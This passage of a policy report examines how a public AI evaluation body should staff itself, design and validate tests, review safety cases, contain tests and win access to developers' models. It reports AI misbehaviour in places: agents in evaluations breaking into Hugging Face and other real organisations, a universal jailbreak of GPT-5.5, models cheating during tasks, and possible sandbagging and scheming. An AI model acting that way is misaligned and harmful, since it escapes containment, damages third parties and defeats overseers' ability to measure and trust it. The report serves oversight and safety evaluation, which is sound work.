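Kratsios, the White House science director, told the July hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to industry. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* a reserve of engineers who could move quickly between frontier developers and public service.

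Short tours bring in people who know how developers currently build models, but new hires take time to become useful. Suppose each spends 10 of the 40 working weeks in their first year learning the tests. If staff in the 96-person body stay four years on average, it hires 24 people a year and loses 240 person-weeks, or the work of six people. With two-year tours, it hires 48 people a year and loses the work of twelve. Replacing the work of the additional six costs $2.4 million a year.

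Permanent staff should therefore maintain the tests and records, while people on short-term appointments bring knowledge that goes out of date, such as how the latest agents work. Borrowing staff is a poor way to fill the whole institution. American agencies can take people temporarily from universities or other agencies, but the Institute for Progress calls such measures piecemeal and doubts that they could support even its limited $26 million version of CAISI.

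### Pay, clearance and foreign-born specialists

Most federal employees are on fixed pay scales, and agencies usually hire through a slow competitive process. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls that process "uniquely dysfunctional". The institute, an advocacy group, also says low-prestige jobs and diversity policies put candidates off. It proposes expanding the "excepted service", a category of posts that agencies can fill outside that process, and using existing powers to raise technical salaries. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends special hiring powers, along with higher pay scales for senior scientists and bonuses for those who stay.

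Exempting a few senior people from ordinary pay rules costs little compared with the rest of the budget. In the worked example, paying each of 15 senior researchers an extra $100,000 a year would add $1.5 million, about 4% of the cost of staff. The higher pay still wouldn't match what a frontier developer might offer, and it may annoy colleagues on ordinary pay. Managers should therefore be able to explain which skills qualify, and they should review the list as the market changes.

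The need for security clearance can exclude people whom good pay would attract. Some tests draw on secret information about nuclear or biological weapons, and officials have to vet anyone who sees it. Watney complains that the United States has no way to clear foreign-born researchers quickly, although such people founded and staff the companies whose models need testing. And if vetting takes six months, someone on a two-year tour can't do classified work for the first quarter of it. Watney's reserve could help if officials vetted its members before the government needed them.

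A body can limit the problem by having a small cleared team handle the secret tests while everyone else, including specialists who can't get clearance, works on public models and general methods. The cleared team needs its own engineers, because engineers without clearance can't repair a test they aren't allowed to see. The Institute for Progress expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments, which have relevant expertise, to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

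### Generalists or domain experts

Only someone who knows biology can tell whether Heron's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. But much of the work in a biology test is the same as in a hacking test. Engineers have to build the software that lets a model use tools, and try several versions of it to find out what the model can really do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

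This suggests teams of one domain expert and two engineers, with engineers moving between teams as the workload changes. The Federation of American Scientists would give 40% to 60% of posts to technical research, 25% to 35% to security work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, and the rest to policy and support. A body can borrow an expert for a rare question, but it should employ at least one person in each field it covers regularly so that someone on the staff can tell when a borrowed expert is wrong.

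### Turnover and dependence on a few people

If each team has only one expert, a resignation can stop a line of testing. The person who leaves may be the only one who remembers why a test has a particular pass mark, or which developer's model needed unusual software. CAISI (now CAISSI) has already lost staff, and in October the White House planned to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In an office of thirty, they would be a tenth of the staff and probably a larger share of its experience. The three may gain influence in the White House, but the centre will need other people to do their work.

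The obvious remedy is to give each team a second person who can run its tests. For five fields, that means five extra posts, which cost $2 million a year in the worked example. Managers under pressure will be tempted to cut these posts because the deputies look like spare capacity. Written procedures are cheaper but take testers' time. Open software such as AISI's Inspect also helps, because a recruit from a university or private firm may already know how to use it, but tests with secret questions or dangerous details can't be shared openly in this way.

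### Shared careers and a shared outlook

People who understand frontier models have often worked at a frontier developer, or hope to. Christiano came from OpenAI, and Burns, who was briefly CAISI's director, came from Anthropic. Tours of duty and Watney's reserve would make moving between developers and overseers routine. This movement, often called a revolving door, can lead to capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. A tester who wants a job at Northgate has a reason to describe Heron's failures gently, even if nobody at Northgate has offered one.

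To limit conflicts of interest, new staff can sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of evaluations of their former employer's models for a year or two. A large body can easily assign those evaluations to others, but a team of three may lose the only person who knows how to test that developer's systems. Staff who leave can wait before joining a company they have tested. If 24 people left each year and the body paid each of them for a six-month wait, at a federal salary of $195,200 a year, the annual cost would be about $2.3 million. An unpaid wait would save that money but would probably deter many of the people the body most wants, especially those on short tours who need to return to industry.

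A shared outlook is harder to prevent because it can develop without a conflict of interest, even in a body that takes no fees from developers. Testers and developers read the same research, use the same tools and may have studied together. When everyone the testers talk to regards a weakness as normal for current models, the testers may stop reporting it as one. Kalkar and colleagues see the beginnings of capture in the growing use of embedded evaluators. They argue that when evaluation routinely happens on a developer's terms, it comes to serve the developer's purposes. They also warn of ideological capture. Staff who joined because they fear an AI catastrophe could exaggerate weak evidence of danger, and staff who admire the technology could play down strong evidence.

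A mix of people who have and haven't worked in AI is better than a staff of outsiders alone. Hiring only outsiders would avoid much of this problem, but they would miss things that an insider would recognise. Someone who has investigated air crashes or audited banks will ask basic questions that AI researchers no longer think to ask, though they will need months of technical training. A colleague who has had no dealings with the developer can also review each important finding.

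Rotating testers breaks up relationships with developers that have grown too comfortable, but new testers have to learn each developer's systems. If that takes the 15 people on an evaluation an extra week, replacing the whole group for each of the year's 32 evaluations would take 480 person-weeks, the work of 12 people, and cost $4.8 million. Replacing the group every two years for each developer would take 60 person-weeks a year and cost $600,000. A two-year rotation looks affordable, particularly if one or two people stay on each time to pass on what the others learned.

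## Developing test methods that hold up

A body that rotates its testers needs methods that give similar results whoever applies them. When a new team gets a worse result for Heron than the last team, somebody has to work out whether Heron changed, a tester made a mistake, or the difference was due to chance. AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026 are a good example because AISI published its doubts along with its results.

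### From a threat to a finding

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with a system and how. It has to be specific, because a question like "Could criminals misuse the model?" is too vague to test. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the threat was an attacker who already has access to a company's network and directs a model to take over the rest of it. Writing a threat model requires people who know how real attacks happen.

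Task designers then build something the model can attempt. AISI already had a set of "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, and Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones. But each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over. This work needs professional hackers to make the steps realistic, and engineers to make sure that a failure reflects the model's limits rather than a broken machine. Even a carefully designed test can fail to measure the intended skill. Mythos at first failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, but because it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

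The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Machine-learning engineers use a small set of practice tasks to adjust the software that gives the model its tools, then run the real test on separate tasks so that they aren't tuning it to the answers. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in each attempt on the network. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the result probably understates what the model can do.

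AISI allows far fewer tokens when it measures trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a trend. That makes sense for comparing models over time, but a decision about how dangerous a model is should rest on the larger allowance, since attackers won't keep to the cap.

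Testers repeat each task because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the model cheated. The work requires engineers who can keep many runs going at once and patient people to read what the model did.

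A human baseline shows how hard a task is. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". A two-hour horizon means the model would probably complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. Collecting baselines is an experiment on people, so an evaluation body needs someone who can design such experiments and recruit experts for them.

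Baselines are also expensive and rough. AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its shorter cyber tasks, and its figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the people who failed would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, because times from successful attempts alone understate how hard the tasks were. But the speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A body can therefore trust such figures more for trends than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

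That line is the threshold, the result at which somebody has to act. Suppose Northgate must strengthen Heron's safeguards if Heron completes the network attack in at least 10% of runs. An attacker can keep trying, and with a 10% chance each time, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success, so the threshold is less strict than it may sound. A statistician can calculate those odds, but officials who answer to the public should decide how much risk to accept before anyone sees Heron's result.

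Finally, someone has to write a conclusion no stronger than the test supports. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The writer needs to understand the test in detail, and a colleague from outside the team should then check whether a minister reading quickly would understand the conclusion correctly.

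### What ten attempts can show

Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the same model later did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with a small sample. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the interval is:

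[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it gives about 31% to 83%, so the two ranges overlap a great deal. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in ten runs each, a gap of three or more successes would appear about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the newer version is stronger, which is that this version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

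To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, a body would need about 42 runs of each version. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $500, so the 84 runs would cost $42,000, about a tenth of what one employee costs in the earlier worked example. Extra runs are therefore a cheap improvement, provided the developer allows enough time for them.

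Testers need even more attempts when a model keeps failing. Ten failures in ten attempts would not be enough for Northgate to claim that Heron's success rate was below the 10% threshold, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The body would need 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it was below 1%.

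Counting completed steps gives more information from each run. AISI found that Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But a model that gets stuck on the tenth step may never attempt the rest, so the steps can't be treated as 32 separate trials.

More runs also can't make up for having too few kinds of task. METR had only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said the resulting uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates was often a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to the curve METR fitted lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

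### Why tests expire

A test stops being useful when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR enlarged its original March 2025 task set in January 2026, but by February METR (2026) was reporting that even the larger set was nearly too easy to measure the best models. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had a similar problem with its short-form cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

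In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was the second major renewal, about ten months after the first, whereas the Institute for Progress had expected a finished test to last for years. Even with the new tasks, METR's staff were not confident that they had caught up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

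Making tasks longer soon becomes unaffordable. AISI estimates that METR's time horizons for software tasks have doubled about every four months since late 2024. Suppose a body wants 50 tasks at the limit of what the best models can do, and pays three experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task. If the limit is now 16 hours, the cost of these baselines grows as follows.

| When the body builds the tasks | Length of each task | Cost of baselines |
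|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | $240,000 |
| In one year | 128 hours | $1.9 million |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | $15.4 million |

A task of 1,024 hours is about six months of full-time work. At that length, the baselines alone would cost 40% as much as the 96-person body's entire staff, and several new models would come out before the results arrived.

A body will therefore have to change the kind of test as well as its length. Some of METR's new tasks need judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Such a task leaves models plenty of room to improve, but experts have to mark the answers, and they may disagree. AISI is making its networks harder to attack by adding active defenders, which real attackers would face.

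Tests become obsolete at different times in different subjects. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. If those horizons also doubled every four months, they would take about two years to reach the software horizons METR measured. The body can therefore spend first on the subjects where models are closest to the top score.

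When the body does replace a test, it should run some models on both versions. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test. METR did this in January and found that its long-run trend, which goes back to models such as GPT-2, had a doubling time of 196 days on both the old and new tasks (METR, 2026). The body also has to keep most of its questions secret, because developers might train on them, even by accident. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks.

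In the worked example, everyone spends half their time on methods, for a total of 1,920 person-weeks a year. If the body maintains ten sets of tests and replaces each one every ten months, it has to build twelve a year. Spending 160 person-weeks on each set, or four people's work for a year, would leave no time for research into better methods. A founder who also wants that research should plan for fewer subjects or more staff.

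### Reviewing a developer's safety argument

A direct test shows what a model did in one set-up, but someone still has to argue that the set-up resembles the real danger. Some developers now include this argument in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An outside body can review the safety case as well as test the model.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers never intended. The argument depends on two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The second, which DeepMind based on test results, is that Gemini lacked the necessary stealth or awareness.

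*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenged both premises. Against the first, the reviewers cited disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error made the trading firm Knight Capital place unintended orders for 45 minutes, which lost it more than $460 million. The second example is weaker because the reviewers themselves set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, but a scheming model could presumably exploit the same weakness, which is that ordinary checks can miss a single bad change. DeepMind's first premise therefore needs more support.

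On the second premise, the reviewers judged that DeepMind had moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on the particular tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities they measured in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The reviewers also didn't know whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini, or whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If DeepMind had a formal analysis of hazards, the reviewers hadn't seen it. Barrett and colleagues could therefore show that the argument had serious gaps, but not how dangerous Gemini was.

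Their review took six people about a day a week for three months. That is roughly 16 person-weeks, about a quarter of the work of a full evaluation in the worked example, but three months is too long for most release schedules. Barrett and colleagues think that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good defence against wishful thinking. But a reviewer with that aim will almost always find something, so a body needs to decide in advance which gaps are serious enough to block a release.

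Testing and review work best together. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. Because the developer fills in the checklist, the evaluation body should verify at least a few of the answers.

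### Checking the testers' work

METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can check its calculations. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who read METR's chart as a steady climb in difficulty would miss this. In March 2026, METR also fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its published measurements.

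Two bodies that use the same software, such as AISI's Inspect, can also check each other's results by rerunning tests without rebuilding them. In June 2026 AISI began releasing more of the tools behind its evaluations. But if the shared software is faulty, both bodies may get the same wrong answer and mistake their agreement for confirmation. For the most important findings, the second body should write its own scoring code.

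Software can't show whether the people using it are competent. Medical laboratories check competence with proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory samples whose contents the organiser already knows. There seems to be no established equivalent for AI evaluators, but one would be easy to set up. The organiser could plant 20 examples of cheating among 200 records of a model's work and see how many each tester finds. A tester who finds 12 needs more training than one who finds 18, and a tester who reports 60 would waste the developer's time with false alarms. The organiser would have to change the examples every year, for the same reason that AI tests expire.

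The international network of institutes has gone further and tested models jointly. It has published three exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each of the ten member institutes did and found no exercise published since then.

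The exercises revealed problems that a single institute would probably have missed. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which an institute testing only in English would not have discovered.

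The exercises were weaker as a check on methods. In each one, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. An institute that only marks the answers can't tell whether the lead institute set up the models properly. Australia ran independent tests in both of the later exercises, and future exercises could make this routine by asking at least one other institute to repeat a sample of the runs from scratch.

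### When a test reaches real systems

Kalkar and colleagues mention a "rash" of breaches by AI agents in 2026, including one in which many agents entered outside repositories. Some of that year's breaches began during evaluations. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another.

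The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, the tester, discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. One model's harmful software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

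Any organization that runs such tests has a duty to contain them. The test network should have no route to real systems, because telling a model to stay inside the test does not contain it. Someone outside the test team should look for such a route before the first run, since the people who configured the network are the least likely to notice their own mistakes. During the runs, someone on duty needs the authority to stop everything without asking a manager. It is also sensible to start with a few agents and add more only after checking what the first ones did. These precautions take time, and they matter most when a developer has removed the model's safeguards for the test.

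Containment makes tests less realistic, because real attackers use the open internet. AISI's plan to simulate defenders and incident response seems a better compromise than testing a model on live systems. A body that still wants to test on a real network needs the owner's written permission and a way to keep the model off other networks.

The duty to notify starts as soon as the body suspects that a test has escaped, even if it doesn't yet know how. It should warn the affected organisation first, then the developer and the national cybersecurity agency. To do that within hours, it needs a list of people to call and logs that link each outside action to a particular run. It should also warn other evaluators, who may have made the same mistake, while withholding details that would help an attacker. An evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality needs a written exception for these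 warnings, because an affected organisation, such as a hospital, can't protect its patients' records from a breach it doesn't know about.

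## Securing access to AI systems and the power to act on findings

An evaluator has to negotiate that kind of exception before testing starts, along with everything else it wants to see and publish. Those terms limit what it can conclude. An evaluator that tests only the version of Heron on sale can report how it answers, but can't say whether Northgate's managers ignored a warning before releasing it.

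### What each kind of access supports

| What the evaluator sees | What it can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How Heron responds to customers, and to the attacks the evaluator tried | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without safeguards | What Heron could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Whether Heron cheated, or noticed that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
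| Internal documents | Whether Northgate followed its policy, and whether its evidence supports its claims | What nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Which problems the documents omit, and where to look next | Whether a memory is accurate, unless other evidence confirms it |
| Usage logs | What people and AI agents have actually done with Heron | Uses that nobody logged |

Which version of a system evaluators can test matters as much as how deep their access is. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

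When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, and the risk then depends partly on how well the company monitors its own agents. Apollo, a British company that tests models for scheming, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of work, but the incident supports its argument.

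Reading a developer's reasoning can expose faults that no test of the model would find. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, which was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and wording.

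Usage logs are often the hardest to get, because the hospital or employer using a product may hold them or may never have collected them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access to organisations that use AI as well as to developers.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google can't see the prompts that an outside evaluator gives its model.

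### Access by agreement

The quickest way for evaluators to get access is to ask companies for it. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both CAISI and AISI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Such agreements can give evaluators extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw records of the models' reasoning.

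But the developer usually chooses the question that an outside evaluator investigates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as those that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator who only checks claims may miss problems that no claim covers. The developer also chooses when the evaluation stops, as AISI discovered in September.

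### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding is supposed to solve both problems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI qualified its promise by publishing principles that called for proportionate access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*).

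Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developer.

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can still answer a narrow question well but can't vouch for a whole company.

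OpenAI tried a smaller version before the pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work with OpenAI's code, documentation and some of its technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

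Then, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations:

- Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
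- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, for example, let its team read relevant code and training data, see the models' reasoning and query versions saved partway through training. But OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because the material is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

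Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's employees have more freedom than the outside assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people it hadn't already approved, that no standards for embedding exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team.

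In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noticed a larger gap in that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. By this report's definitions, OpenAI has given access to evaluators but not to an auditor.

Access to staff is also less useful if they are afraid to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. An embedding agreement should therefore state in writing what employees may discuss, and protect them when they discuss it.

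Altman has not yet kept his promise, but these pilots show outsiders far more than a test of the finished product would. A second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce hope to run in early 2027, would be a better test of OpenAI's intentions because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

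Anthropic said this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

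The companies' fear is reasonable, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If Northgate's training method rewards Heron for cheating, a reader can't judge the danger without knowing something about the method. Someone has to decide which details to remove, and existing arrangements differ on whether readers will know that anything was removed.

After the summer trial at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could go further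 and state that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

An evaluator should probably insist on at least the right to disclose redactions, since without it readers can't distinguish a clean report from a censored one. But even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom faces some pressure as long as developers decide whether to invite it back. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident, but they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

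### What the EU can compel

The EU AI Office can examine general-purpose AI models without an invitation from their developers. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them, which it exercises through the Office, came into force on 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 set out four steps the Commission can take.

1. The Office can ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act obliges it to keep, or for anything else necessary to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.
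2. If the answers aren't enough, or the Office is investigating a "systemic risk" (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model. It can demand technical access, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
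4. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, ignores or misleads a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a measure. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to respond first, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

If Northgate had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. The limit is the same for refusing access as for breaking the safety duties, so Northgate couldn't count on a smaller fine by refusing access to Heron.

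The Office sent its first information requests, the mildest of these powers, in August 2026. It will face a harder test when a developer refuses one. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so the Office may have to act after the model is already in use. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so the Office will also find it harder to regulate models that developers use only internally, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise.

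Courts can also compel evidence, though usually after harm has occurred. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

Voluntary agreements are the fastest of these routes, and embedding could reveal the most, but only legal power works when a developer refuses. This is another reason to pair a testing body with a separate regulator. Developers might agree to more if they knew that refusing would only lead to a formal request from the regulator.

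### A procedure for disputes

Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for disputes between evaluators and companies. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether Heron could help an amateur make a pathogen. Before testing, it records a plan that states the question, the version of Heron, the methods the laboratory will use and the evidence it needs. It must document and justify any later change. This stops the laboratory from picking a convenient test after seeing the results, and makes it harder for Northgate to claim that the laboratory is trying to obtain the company's secrets.

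An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies a similar rule to researchers who want data from large online platforms. The oversight body also checks the laboratory's security, including staff security, and can confine the most sensitive material to a controlled environment that restricts copying.

Northgate objects to handing over the version without safeguards because somebody might steal it, so it has to propose an alternative, such as running the tests on its own premises. If the laboratory thinks the alternative won't answer the question, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. OpenAI's November protocols also cover dispute resolution, but a voluntary agreement is weaker protection than a duty to obey an arbitrator.

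Arbitration has to be quick. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers, so a three-month arbitration could end after Northgate had replaced Heron. A reasonable starting point would be to give the company five working days to object and the arbitrator ten to decide.

If evidence is still missing, the laboratory should be able to report a finding of insufficient evidence, but this alone won't stop a company from withholding. Suppose Northgate thinks Heron has a 40% chance of failing and that failure would cost €100 million in delayed sales. Full cooperation then has an expected cost of €40 million. Withholding would cost Northgate less if a finding of insufficient evidence cost it nothing, but more if the finding cost €50 million.

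But a company that is 90% sure its model will fail would still prefer to lose €50 million, and that is the company the evaluator most needs to inspect. The consequence of insufficient evidence therefore has to be close to the consequence of failing. Northgate could face the same restrictions on selling Heron until it supplied the evidence, without any finding of wrongdoing, since some records may not exist.

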